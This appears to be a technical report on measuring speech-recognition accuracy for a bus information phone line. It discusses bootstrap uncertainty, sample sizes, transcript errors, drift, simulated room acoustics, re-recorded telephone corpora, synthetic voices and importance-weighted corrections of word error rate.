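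Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared two ways of bootstrapping on recordings of meetings. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data with replacement and recalculating the score. The standard error of the difference in WER between two recognisers was 0.067 points when they resampled individual utterances, and 0.153 when they resampled whole blocks, each containing everything one speaker said in one meeting. The ratio of the squared errors is about 5.2, so the 25,741 utterances gave only as much precision as about 4,900 independent ones. In a simulation with strongly correlated errors, the 95% intervals from the utterance-level method contained the true difference just 41% of the time.

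Here is how the developer might work out a sample size, again with invented numbers. Suppose that callers' own long-run WERs have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the WER on a single utterance varies around the caller's own figure with a standard deviation of 30 points. For simplicity, let all utterances be the same length. With K callers and m utterances from each,

(standard error)² = 8²/K + 30²/(K × m)

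To estimate the service's WER to within about 2 points, the developer needs a standard error of 1 point. That gives K = 64 + 900/m.

| Utterances per caller | Callers needed | Utterances to transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 964 | 964 |
| 5 | 244 | 1,220 |
| 20 | 109 | 2,180 |
| 100 | 73 | 7,300 |

The developer needs more than 64 callers, however much speech each one provides. If the developer transcribed 96 utterances from each of 10 callers, a calculation that ignored which caller each utterance came from would give a margin of about 2 points, but the real margin would be 5.3. Five utterances from each of 244 callers is probably the best value in the table, because finding a new caller on a live line costs little and transcription costs a lot.

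Even resampling by speaker fails when there are very few speakers. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested whether background information helped language models transcribe interviews with eight people. Resampling by interviewee made the interval for one model narrower, which the paper warns against reading as stronger evidence. For another model, the interval ran from −25.5 to +14.6 points, which rules out almost nothing. Michael and colleagues trained a detector that had some success with frustrated one-word answers in their first six calls but caught none of the 18 such answers in the next 24 calls.

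Vendors often recommend an amount of test audio by duration. Microsoft's *Test accuracy of a custom speech model* recommends 30 minutes to 5 hours of representative audio, but half an hour could come from three long calls or three hundred short answers. The bus line can identify repeat callers by a scrambled version of their phone number. Where no such identifier exists, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes how to estimate which utterances to group together and resample those groups.

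### Calls that never reach the sample

Michael and colleagues' voice agent asks patients at the start of each call whether researchers may use their data, and the study includes only those who agreed. That is the proper way to do it, but people who refuse may differ from people who agree. If everyone speaks about the same number of words, the resulting error is

field WER − measured WER = share who refuse × (WER of refusers − WER of the rest)

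Suppose 30% of the bus line's callers refuse to be recorded, and the recogniser's WER is 25% on them and 15% on everyone else. The test will show a WER of 15% when the figure across all callers is 18%, and a larger sample of willing callers won't change that. The developer can't measure the refusers' WER without their recordings. Where privacy rules allow it, the developer can at least compare how long the two groups' calls last and how often each group hangs up early.

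Removing personal details changes the recordings too. *CASPER* (2025), a collection of spontaneous speech, used automatic transcripts to find participants' names and replaced them with silence in the audio. This method can miss names that the recogniser transcribed wrongly. The names left in the data would then be mostly ones that recogniser gets wrong, so a test on them would understate its accuracy on names. Men and colleagues went further and released synthesised readings of the logged requests instead of the users' voices, which keeps the users' words but removes the effects of their accents, rooms and microphones.

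The system may also save only the audio that triggers it, as Amazon's wake-word detector did, which leaves out its misses. A telephone system may save only part of a word. In Mairievox, 36% of the errors on valid words arose because the software that detects the start and end of speech had cut the word short. If the bus line saves only what its detector passes on, its test recordings will be cut short too, and a release with a better detector will look no better than the old one. Recording some randomly chosen calls from beginning to end, regardless of how the system handled them, avoids this problem.

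Recording faults can also look like system faults. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers' scores for a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants. When an applicant disconnected and rejoined, the software started a second recording that overwrote the first. Reviewers may have blamed the agent for some failures that happened only in the recording.

### Errors in the reference transcripts

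The human transcripts used to calculate WER can contain errors. Bestvater and colleagues had people transcribe about 600 radio clips, 100 of them twice. The two human versions differed by 2.57% WER, while the machine version differed from the human one by 5.14%. When human disagreement is half as large as the machine's error rate, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two recognisers could easily be due to who transcribed the clips.

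Artificial Analysis corrected the transcripts of two public test sets by hand. Average WER fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches and by 5.6 points on company earnings calls. On VoxPopuli, WER fell by 5.1 points for Whisper Large v3 but rose by 1.4 points for Google's Chirp 2. The firm dropped a third test set of recorded meetings because correcting it would have taken too many judgement calls.

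*asr_eval* (2026) points out that random mistakes in transcripts raise every system's WER by a similar amount and usually don't change the ranking. Transcribers' consistent habits are more harmful, because a recogniser can learn them. In that study, further training appeared to improve a version of Whisper by about 3% on a Russian test set. When the researchers carefully relabelled 500 of the test items, allowing several correct answers where the audio permitted them, the improvement fell to zero. The model had probably learned the transcribers' conventions without getting better at recognising speech. A developer who buys training and test transcripts from the same supplier runs the same risk.

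Many teams save money by having people correct machine output instead of typing from scratch. This can favour the recogniser that produced the draft, since tired correctors tend to leave plausible mistakes uncorrected. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish lessons, used corrected Zoom transcripts and checked them against transcripts people made from the audio alone. This check is useful but covered only 5.61 minutes of speech. The bus line's developer should have a random part of the test set transcribed twice, at least once without a machine draft.

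### How a match ages

Even a perfect sample describes the service only as it was when the developer drew it. Bus companies add routes, people buy new phones, and an advertising campaign can bring in first-time callers. Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent has some of the best measurements of such changes so far. The agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, and between March and August 2026 reviewers scored 2,611 of them in 14 batches, about one every two weeks.

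The mix of applicants changed a lot between March and August. Software and engineering jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of the applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for jobs posted in August. The applicants in a test set drawn in the spring would have differed noticeably from the people the agent was interviewing by the end of the summer.

The agent's quality scores also changed, both at releases and between them. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the last release. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name, or the applicants may have been different. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell which, because the scored recordings were stored without information about the job or the applicant. This is a strong reason to store the factors in the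 table above with every recording.

They also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. Their model treats quality as drifting at random, so that after h weeks without a new evaluation

variance of the forecast = P + q × h

P is the uncertainty left after the last evaluation, and q is the variance each week adds. The forecast's standard deviation, in units of the quality index's standard deviation, grows to 0.18 after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the size of the largest change that accompanied any release, and the firm could no longer tell whether a change that big had happened. The 95% range for the five-week estimate is 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement came in one jump, so five weeks is a rough guide at best, even for this agent.

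A change of labellers can hide drift or look like drift. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined in May, the agent's steady improvement disappeared from the raw averages. This could be corrected only because the original reviewer kept scoring part of every batch.

For the bus line, a practical approach is to draw a small new sample every month or so and keep the old test set for comparison. If the same recogniser does worse on the new calls than the old ones, and the labelling hasn't changed, the calls have become harder to recognise.

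### Official requirements

Official texts cover representative test data only in general terms. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, systems should be tested in conditions like those of use, and evaluations involving people should represent the relevant population. Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, test data for high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use as far as the system's purpose requires. An agent that interviews job applicants in Europe would probably count as high-risk, but a phone line that gives bus times probably wouldn't. Neither text specifies how many speakers are enough or how old a test set may be.

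## Building test audio by simulation and re-recording

A developer can't sample calls from a service that doesn't exist yet, and even a busy line may get too few calls of a rare kind to test on. The developer can instead build recordings by processing clean speech on a computer so that it resembles a call, playing clean speech through real equipment, or generating the speech with a synthesiser. The developer can then also test the same sentence with and without a bus engine in the background, which real calls don't allow.

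### The mixing recipe

The standard recipe combines clean speech s, a room impulse response h and a recording of noise n:

x = s * h + g × n

The asterisk means convolution, and the gain g sets how loud the noise is. The steps are:

1. Record the speech close to the microphone, in a room with almost no echo.
2. Convolve it with the room impulse response.
3. Choose g to give the target SNR, and add the noise.
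4. Apply the device, meaning its microphone's frequency response, its own hiss and any noise suppression.
5. Apply the channel. For a telephone call, this means removing the frequencies the network doesn't carry, running the codec and dropping packets as often as the real network does.

To illustrate the second step, suppose h is 1, 0, 0.5, which represents the direct sound and a half-strength echo two samples later. If the speech is 4, 2, 1, the microphone receives 4, 2, 3, 1, 0.5. The third value is 3 because the third speech sample (1) arrives together with the echo of the first (half of 4).

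The codec comes last because a real codec compresses speech and noise together. If the noise were added afterwards, the codec would compress the speech without it.

To find the gain, let P_s be the power of the speech after convolution and P_n the power of the noise recording. Multiplying a signal by g multiplies its power by g², so

SNR = 10 × log10(P_s / (g² × P_n))

and therefore

g = √(P_s / (P_n × 10^(SNR/10)))

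Suppose P_s is 0.0025 and P_n is 0.01, in the units of the audio file, and the developer wants an SNR of 5 dB. Since 10^0.5 is 3.16, g is √(0.0025 / 0.0316), or 0.28. The developer scales the noise to 28% of its recorded amplitude, which reduces its power to 0.00079. The speech then has 3.16 times as much power as the noise, which is 5 dB.

Pauses can make this calculation wrong. If the caller is silent for half the clip, the average speech power over the whole clip is half the power while they are talking. A developer who used the whole-clip average would add noise that is 3 dB too quiet, and the words would have an SNR of 8 dB. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, a paper on recognising speech from across a room, avoid this error by measuring speech and noise power only while the person is speaking.

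They place the talker and the noise sources in a simulated room, measure the resulting SNR at the microphone, and sort the recordings into SNR bands, discarding any that fall between two bands. They don't choose a gain in advance because reverberation builds up differently in each room, which makes the level of a source a poor predictor of the SNR at the microphone.

The noise also needs the echoes of the space where it is heard. A recording made inside a bus already contains them and can be mixed in directly, but a ringtone recorded without echo needs its own impulse response for the phone's intended position.

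### Where the room response comes from

**Measurement.** An engineer uses a loudspeaker to play a tone that sweeps through all the frequencies, records it at the microphone, and calculates from the recording what a click would have sounded like. This response captures the effect of everything in the room, but only for one position of the loudspeaker and microphone. *Treble10* (Mullins, Götz and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier public collection has about 1,400 measured responses from nine rooms, and describes measuring tens of thousands of rooms as infeasible.

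Well-funded groups can build large collections, though. Vinnikov et al. (2024), at Microsoft, used 15,000 real acoustic transfer functions, which contain the same information as impulse responses, to simulate 1,000 hours of meetings for training. They recorded 280 real meetings in 30 rooms for their benchmark. Simulating training data and recording test data seems sensible when a company can afford it.

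**Geometric methods** treat sound as rays that bounce off surfaces. The simplest is the image-source method, which replaces each reflection with a mirror image of the talker behind the wall. Suppose the talker and the microphone are 2 metres apart and each is 1 metre from the same wall. The mirror image is 1 metre behind the wall and √(2² + 2²) metres, or 2.83 metres, from the microphone, so the reflection travels 0.83 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 2.4 milliseconds later. Its amplitude is 2/2.83, or 71%, of the direct sound's, less whatever the wall absorbs. A program repeats this for reflections of reflections and adds them all up.

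Ray methods are fast, and free software for them is widely available. But low-pitched sound doesn't behave much like a ray. At 100 Hz, near the bottom of many men's voices, the wavelength is 3.4 metres, so the sound bends round seats and people. It also resonates, so it is loud in some parts of a room and faint in others.

**Wave-based methods** solve the equation for how pressure waves move through air, so they automatically account for bending and resonance. The computation required rises steeply with frequency, so many simulators are hybrids that solve the wave equation up to a crossover frequency and trace rays above it. Saini and colleagues put the crossover at 2 kHz. Most of the energy in consonants lies above that, so the ray method still handles the sounds a recogniser most needs to tell words apart.

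Mullins and colleagues used a 5 kHz crossover for Treble10, a free collection of more than 3,000 simulated responses from ten furnished rooms. The rooms are two bathrooms, two bedrooms, two living rooms, two living rooms with a hallway, and two meeting rooms. Each has five sound sources and a grid of microphone positions half a metre apart at three heights. Average reverberation times range from 0.19 seconds in one meeting room to 0.87 seconds in one of the living rooms. The collection also includes responses for a small six-microphone device and speech with reverberation already added.

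Treble10 would suit the developer of a smart speaker for the home. Its largest room is 46 cubic metres, and the dataset includes no bus, station or street. Its ready-made speech comes from LibriSpeech, a public test set of audiobook readings that developers of many speech recognisers have had years to tune against. A developer would therefore do better to convolve Treble10's room impulse responses with new speech.

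Is the extra physics worth paying for? Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, measured 72 impulse responses in two rooms and recreated each one with three simulators. They then ran three audio programs on speech convolved with each version. One was a neural network that removes reverberation, and they scored its output with an automatic measure of speech quality. The scores on simulated responses had these correlations with the scores on measured ones:

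| Simulator | Correlation with measured responses |
|---|---|
| Wave-based | 0.92 |
| Ray-based, with detailed surfaces and loudspeaker | 0.68 |
| Ray-based, with simpler surfaces and loudspeaker | 0.28 |

The wave-based simulator also did best on every other measure in the study. But the gap between the two ray-based simulators is larger here than the gap between ray-based and wave-based simulation, so a good description of the surfaces and the loudspeaker may matter at least as much as the type of solver. The correlations compare recordings within one program, so they don't establish that a simulator would rank competing programs correctly, which a developer choosing between products needs. The researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells the wave-based simulator.

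A training experiment from the same company suggests that giving image-source rooms realistic sizes and reverberation times is a simpler way to get some of the benefit of hybrid simulation. In *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations*, Götz, Milo and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a program that cleans up speech before recognition. They trained one on image-source rooms with random sizes and reverberation times, one on image-source rooms with realistic sizes and times, and one on hybrid simulations. When tested on speech convolved with measured responses, the hybrid copy had a median WER 4.3 points lower than the copy trained on random rooms and 1.9 points lower than the copy trained on realistic ones.

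So roughly half of the benefit came just from choosing plausible rooms. The rest wasn't all due to wave physics, since the hybrid rooms also had furniture and a more accurate model of the microphone array. The simulated audio was used for training, and the results may differ for test audio. Still, a developer on a small budget should probably get the room sizes and reverberation times right before paying for a better solver.

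### The Far-Field ASR Leaderboard

The most thorough public test built this way is the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard (ASR is automatic speech recognition). Treble Technologies (2026) launched it in June 2026 with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone can submit a model by giving its Hugging Face name, and the model runs on a hidden test set once a moderator approves the request.

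For the source speech, 15 people each read 80 English sentences in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs nearly all echoes. Thirteen were not native speakers. Saini and colleagues convolved the usable recordings with hybrid impulse responses from 14 furnished rooms and added one or two noise sources. The simulated device removes sound below 70 Hz and adds a little hiss. In the moving conditions, the impulse response changes continuously as the talker follows a path through the room.

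There are nine conditions, with 15,637 clips in total. The figures below cover the top 15 of the 24 models on the leaderboard when the paper appeared in September 2026.

| Condition | Average WER | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% |
| Office, measured responses | 29.0% | 20.0–45.0% |
| Office, simulated responses | 27.7% | 18.6–42.6% |
| Talker still, SNR 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% |
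| Talker still, SNR 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% |
| Talker still, SNR −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% |
| Talker moving, SNR 14 dB or more | 11.5% | 8.2–16.8% |
| Talker moving, SNR 8 to 12 dB | 23.2% | 15.3–32.3% |
| Talker moving, SNR −2 to 6 dB | 43.5% | 30.7–60.0% |

These models' error rates differ little on clean speech but widely in noise and echo. Models that their developers had compressed to run faster were about as accurate as the others near the microphone but fell furthest behind in the loudest noise. The two smallest versions of Whisper had error rates of 117% and 137% in that noise, mostly because they invented text. A developer who chose a small model for its clean-speech score could find it much less accurate in noisy conditions.

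The leaderboard ranks models by their average score across the close-microphone condition and the three conditions with a still talker. The models differ by at most 1.6 points on the close microphone but by up to 28.6 in the loudest noise, so the loudest noise largely determines the ranking. That may suit a bus line, but for a dictation program used in quiet offices, the scores for individual conditions are a better guide than the average.

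The simulation was checked against real measurements in only one office. Saini and colleagues measured 44 responses there, with bare brick walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels, and simulated the same 44. Average WER was 1.3 points higher with the measured responses (their 95% interval is 0.7 to 1.9), so the simulated office was slightly too easy, although they describe the remaining differences as roughly centred on zero. For fragile models, the two WERs differed by up to 12.7 points. Both versions used the chamber recordings instead of speech recorded in the office, so the check covers only the simulated echoes.

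The organisers keep the test audio secret so that no model can train on it, which is an advantage over older public sets. They don't accept models that run only on their owner's servers, because testing one would mean sending the audio to the owner. Many commercial recognisers work that way, so a developer who plans to buy one can't look up its score. The test also has no telephone codec or lost packets, so the bus line's developer would have to add them.

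### Playing speech through real equipment

A developer can play recorded speech in a real room or over a real telephone line and record the result, instead of calculating how the room or line would change it. The original transcripts stay valid because the words haven't changed.

The classic case is NTIMIT, made in 1990 by sending an existing collection, TIMIT, through the American telephone network. TIMIT consists of 6,300 sentences read by 630 speakers. Spitz's *Collection and Analysis of Data from Real Users* describes how an artificial mouth (a loudspeaker that radiates sound roughly as a mouth does) played each sentence into a telephone handset held in a test frame. The room was acoustically isolated, so the recordings contain the telephone's effects but no background noise.

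NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and most of New England, described the routing in *The NTIMIT Speech Database* (1990). Its laboratory called a test unit in a distant exchange, which called a second telephone in the laboratory and joined the two calls, so each sentence travelled to the exchange and back. Half the sentences went through exchanges in the New York area and half through nine other areas, which also involved long-distance carriers. The engineers gave each area about the same mix of men, women and dialects.

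They suspected that distance would predict line quality poorly, so they also sent two calibration signals to every exchange: a steady tone to reveal noise and distortion, and a sweep to reveal which frequencies the line loses. Such signals are worth including whenever speech is re-recorded, because without them it is very hard to work out later why one batch of recordings is worse than another.

Chigier's *Phonetic Classification on Wide-Band and Telephone Quality Speech* used the paired recordings to measure how the telephone network affects a program's ability to identify individual speech sounds. One version of the program was trained and tested on TIMIT, and another on NTIMIT. The error rate was 25.2% without the network and 33.5% with it. Accuracy on the sound "f" fell by 29 points. The network carried only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which cut off much of the hiss that distinguishes such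 sounds. Each version was trained on the kind of speech it was tested on, so the gap reflects information lost in the network rather than unfamiliar audio.

Chigier suggested the ratio of the two error rates, 1.3, as a correction factor for comparing telephone systems with others. But the factor depends on how errors are scored. When the program was allowed three guesses per sound, the error rates were 6.4% and 11.4%, a ratio of 1.8. These programs are also long obsolete, so a factor measured on them is weak evidence about a current recogniser.

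Later researchers re-recorded TIMIT for other channels. *CTIMIT* (George, Brown and colleagues, 1996) covers mobile telephones, and the Linguistic Data Consortium's *WTIMIT 1.0* covers mobile calls that carry a wider range of frequencies. Morales et al. (2008) sent the sentences directly into a single telephone channel, with no artificial mouth or handset. They argue that NTIMIT suits tests across varied lines, whereas their own version is better for studying methods that assume one constant channel. A bus line receives calls over many kinds of connection, so its developer would want test data from varied lines.

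#### Background noise for device tests

Device designers have a further problem, because each new prototype picks up sound differently, even in the same café. Taking every prototype to the café is slow, and conditions there change between visits. The usual solution is to recreate the café in a laboratory. Loudspeakers around the device play recorded noise and an artificial mouth plays the speech, so every prototype is tested with the same sound. The European standards body ETSI has published a method of this kind for testing phones, with a library of noise recordings. Such a test includes the device's real microphones, casing and noise suppression, which are hard to simulate, but it runs no faster than real time. A full run of the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard is about 55 hours of audio, so playing it to ten prototypes one at a time in one laboratory would take more than three weeks, day and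 night.

In *Synthesis of Device-Independent Noise Corpora for Realistic ASR Evaluation*, Gamper, Thomas and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid both recording with each device on location and replaying sound to it through loudspeakers. They recorded speech and noise once, in a form that preserves the direction each sound came from, and separately measured how sensitive a device was to sound from each direction. Combining the two gives an estimate of what that device would have recorded on location. For a new prototype, the developer needs to measure only its directional sensitivity and can reuse the noise recordings.

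The method predicted the SNR at the device to within about 3 dB and the WER to within about 20%. If the 20% is a relative error, the method could predict anywhere from 12% to 18% for a true WER of 15%. In Saini and colleagues' results, average WER differed by 21 points between the middle and low SNR bands, which are centred 8 dB apart, so a 3 dB error could correspond to about 8 points of WER in heavy noise. This comparison is crude because the recognisers are very different, but it suggests that the method, at least as it stood in 2016, could identify a bad microphone design and would struggle to choose between two good ones.

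Recordings labeled "real" may also contain speech played through loudspeakers. TorchRIR's *Related Dynamic Speech and Acoustic Datasets*, a guide to collections with moving talkers, classes a recording as real if the sound crossed a physical space to physical microphones. It notes that some of these collections used loudspeakers instead of live talkers. Such recordings have real echoes, but the speech itself was originally recorded in a studio.

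### Synthetic voices

A speech synthesiser can produce any sentence in as many voices as the developer wants, and the correct transcript is already known. This is most useful for rare words. In a trial on NYNEX's directory enquiries line, Spitz and colleagues collected almost 27,000 answers from real callers, but some cities still appeared fewer than ten times. To fill the gaps, over 400 volunteers called from their own telephones and read out 10,900 city names, which a developer today could synthesise in an afternoon.

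OpenAI converted existing text tests into synthetic speech to test GPT-4o, and described the drawbacks in the model's 2024 system card, a report on its risks and tests. Some text, such as equations and computer code, is awkward to speak. OpenAI also cautioned that synthetic input might not represent what users would send, because it could miss differences in intonation, background noise and people talking over each other.

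A developer can fix part of that by putting the synthetic voice through the mixing recipe, which adds the noise and the room. The voice itself is harder to fix. Tuncer and colleagues' closest imitations of real speakers were also much easier to recognise than the speakers themselves, and Tay and colleagues found synthetic children far easier than real ones. Failure on a synthetic voice is therefore stronger evidence than success. If the recogniser gets "Cemetery Road" wrong when a synthesiser says it clearly, it will probably fail with callers too, and the developer has found a fault with little effort. But a recogniser that gets it right may still fail when the caller has a cold and is on the top deck.

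Some recognisers were also trained on synthetic speech. If one was trained on speech from the same synthesiser the developer uses for testing, it may have an advantage over the others that would disappear with real callers. Testing with two or three unrelated synthesisers makes this advantage easier to notice.

### What constructed recordings leave out

| Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Mixing with measured room responses | Positions nobody measured, and movement between them |
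| Mixing with ray-based responses | Sound bending round obstacles. If the simulated room is an empty box, also the early reflections from furniture |
| Mixing with wave-based or hybrid responses | Anything missing from the computer model of the room |
| Re-recording through a loudspeaker or artificial mouth | The way a live talker turns and moves, and any device or line not in the set-up |
| Noise playback around a device | Wind, rubbing clothes and fingers over the microphone |
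| Synthetic voices | Most hesitations, slips and unusual voices |

Early reflections arrive just after the direct sound, and the ear and the recogniser receive them almost as part of it. A simple reverberation effect may omit them and generate only a smooth fading tail. The image-source software that Treble's researchers used for their training experiment calculates individual reflections until the sound has fallen by 15 dB and then switches to a random tail, which is a reasonable compromise. For a phone lying on a table, the strongest early reflection often comes from the table, so the model should include the table.

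In Saini and colleagues' results, movement raised average WER less than noise did. A moving talker added 1.3 points in the quietest band, 2.7 in the middle one and 2.2 in the loudest, while going from the middle band to the loudest added about 21 points with the talker standing still. They warn that the moving and still recordings are matched only by SNR band, so the small differences are approximate. Their talkers walked around a room with a fixed microphone. A bus passenger holds the phone, so the distance from mouth to microphone changes little unless the phone is on speaker.

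None of the methods in the table produces Lombard speech by itself. The leaderboard's readers sat in a silent chamber, and the software set every sentence to the same level before adding the noise. Raised voices would have improved the SNR in the loudest condition but also changed the sound of the speech, so it is hard to tell whether the 41.3% estimate is too high or too low. The developer can capture Lombard speech by playing bus noise to volunteers through headphones while they talk. The volunteers then speak as people do on a bus, and the recording stays clean enough for mixing.

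Selecting clean speech also removes some of the ways callers actually speak. Of the 1,200 sentences recorded for the leaderboard, a listener rejected 311 (26%) for mispronunciations, hesitations, cut-off sentences or recording faults. This makes sense for a test designed to isolate the effect of rooms, but it would exclude a request like "um, the airport, no, sorry, the station", which a bus information line has to handle.

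Faults are the hardest thing to simulate because the developer has to think of them first. NYNEX's notes on NTIMIT list sentences with another conversation leaking in, sharp pulses, and the dialling tones of someone else's call. Hardly any developers would have thought to simulate these, but they occurred on the real network. Re-recording can also add faults. Many NTIMIT sentences had a strong hum between 30 and 50 Hz. The engineers never found its source, decided it probably didn't come from the network, and filtered it out of every recording. Simulated devices usually have microphones without faults. To test what happens when a microphone is blocked, overloaded or failing, a developer should record with phones that have those problems.

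The largest omission is how people react to the system. A fixed recording contains someone's answer to one particular question, and changing the question can greatly change the answer. In the directory enquiries trial, Spitz and colleagues tried four automated ways of asking callers for a city. The share of callers who said just the name of a city, as the system required, was 15% with one wording and 64% with another. A different NYNEX service asked people what number they had just dialled. There, 19.2% of answers contained something other than digits when a greeting explained the automated system, compared with 4.9% without the greeting, although the developers had expected it to help.

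Callers at the time had little experience of talking to machines, so the percentages will have changed, but the difficulty for testing remains. If the bus line's developer changes "Where to?" to "Please say the name of your stop", mixing can't turn the old answers into the ones callers would give to the new question. The developer has to ask some people the new question and record what they say.

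## Correcting a test score for the mismatch that remains

The developer of the bus-times line may finish a test set and then learn from the call log that real calls are much noisier. If the set contains at least some noisy speech, importance weighting can correct the score without new recordings. It counts each test item in proportion to how common its kind is in the field relative to the test set:

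w(x) = p_field(x) / p_test(x)

Here p_field(x) is the share of field speech that is of kind x, and p_test(x) is the share in the test set. Take three kinds, with invented numbers:

| Condition | Share of test words | Share of callers' words | Weight | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 5% |
| Moderate | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 12% |
| Noisy | 10% | 40% | 4 | 30% |

The plain test WER is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.9%. Multiplying each test share by its weight gives the field share, so the forecast is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 30 = 17.1%, nearly twice as high. The shares must be measured in words, because WER is an error rate per word. If people on noisy buses give shorter answers, their share of the words is smaller than their share of the calls.

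The general form, which *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) derives, is

field error = Σ p_field(x) × error(x) = Σ p_test(x) × w(x) × error(x)

The formula uses the same error(x) for test and field, so it assumes that the error within each kind of input is the same in both places. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that medical statisticians rely on a similar assumption when they estimate how well a prediction model will work in a population with a different "case-mix".

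### What the weights cost

Weighting makes the forecast less precise, because a few items end up counting for a lot. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 equally long utterances in the proportions above, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 700 × 0.184 + 200 × 2.25 + 100 × 16, or about 2,179. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,179, or about 459. If per-utterance WER has a standard deviation of 30 points in every condition, and every utterance comes from a different caller, weighting raises the standard error from 0.95 to 1.4 points.

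Most of the loss comes from the 100 noisy utterances, each of which counts four times. Adding 300 more noisy utterances would raise the effective sample size to about 1,020.

People who train models on weighted data often soften the weights by raising them to a power below 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that a smaller power corrects less of the mismatch but keeps the variance down. With a power of one half, the example's effective sample size is 816 and the forecast is 12.4%. Softening the weights isn't worthwhile here, because the standard error falls by only about a third of a point and the forecast is 4.7 points too low.

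Dividing the data into more kinds makes the assumption of equal error more plausible, but it leaves fewer test examples of each kind. Six factors with three levels each make 729 kinds, so a test set of 1,000 utterances would have few or no examples of most of them. *Stratified Learning* (2021) also warns that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply as the number of features grows.

### Where reweighting fails

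*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states two conditions for the method. The test data must include every kind of input that occurs in the field, and the relation between input and outcome must be the same in both.

If the test set had no noisy speech, the weight for noisy speech would be 0.4 divided by zero, which is undefined. The developer could still forecast a WER of 8.5% for the 60% of speech that is quiet or moderate, but the WER for the whole service, in percent, would be 5.1 + 0.4 × E, where E is the unknown WER in noise. If E is 30%, the total is 17.1%, and if E is 60%, it is 29.1%. The developer cannot find out which total is more accurate by reweighting the quiet and moderate recordings.

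The second condition fails if callers speak differently in noise than the test speakers did, as in Lombard speech. If the WER on real noisy calls is 40% instead of 30%, the field WER is 21.1%, even though the developer had the right shares and plenty of noisy test data.

*Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (Lin, Petridis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a change can be. The researchers tested five systems that use both the sound and a video of the speaker's face. The standard test for these systems, LRS3, consists of clips from TED talks. The researchers built a new test from other online videos, choosing clips to match LRS3 on age, gender, skin tone, head position, SNR, clip length and speaking rate. WER was at most 1.5% on LRS3 and between 14.0% and 23.5% on the new test. With the sound alone, WER rose from 0.8–2.0% to 15.3–23.6%.

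Reweighting on those seven factors would have changed the forecast very little, because the two sets already had nearly the same mix. Mistakes in the new transcripts can't explain much of the gap either, since a manual check of one hour found a WER of 2.3%. Even on words that also occurred in the old test, the systems got 8.5% to 19.0% wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest accent, speaking style and other factors they did not measure as causes. Developers had also spent years tuning such systems against LRS3, so inflated scores on the old test may account for part of the gap.

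The most direct correction is to transcribe some real calls in each condition and compare their WER with the WER on the test. A more elaborate "doubly robust" estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts error from input features. This protects against a mistake in either the weights or the model, but it still requires that the same input lead to the same error in the test and in the field.

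### Estimating errors without transcripts

Once the line is running, it produces plenty of recordings, but transcribing them is expensive. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020) gives two hours of manually transcribed speech as the usual minimum for a reliable WER. Several methods try to estimate the errors using only the audio and the recogniser's output.

The correction that takes the least work uses the recogniser's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each word it outputs. Words it leaves out have no score. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) had to exclude 7,489 such words from its analysis of 810 transcripts. A recogniser that skips half a sentence could therefore still have high confidence scores for the rest.

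*Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. Each method had to sort recordings into four classes by word error rate (WER): no errors, up to 10%, 10% to 30%, and above 30%. The test took its speech, noise and rooms from different collections than those used to develop the methods.

| Basis of the prediction | Recordings placed in the right class |
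|---|---|
| Exact SNR of the mixture | 60.9% |
| Best automatic measure of speech quality | 62.6% |
| The model's average probability for its own output | 68.3% |
| Fe-WER, which predicts WER from the audio and the transcript | 69.7% |
| A small classifier using the model's internal representation of the audio | 79.6% |

When the researchers simply asked the model whether its transcription would be reliable, it usually answered yes, even when it then made many errors.

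The weak result for SNR also limits how well reweighting by SNR can correct a test score. The SNR at which the model reached a WER of 10% varied widely between recordings, even within one type of noise. A band of "noisy" calls therefore mixes easy and hard ones, and its average WER will be higher in the field if the field has a larger share of hard ones than the test set.

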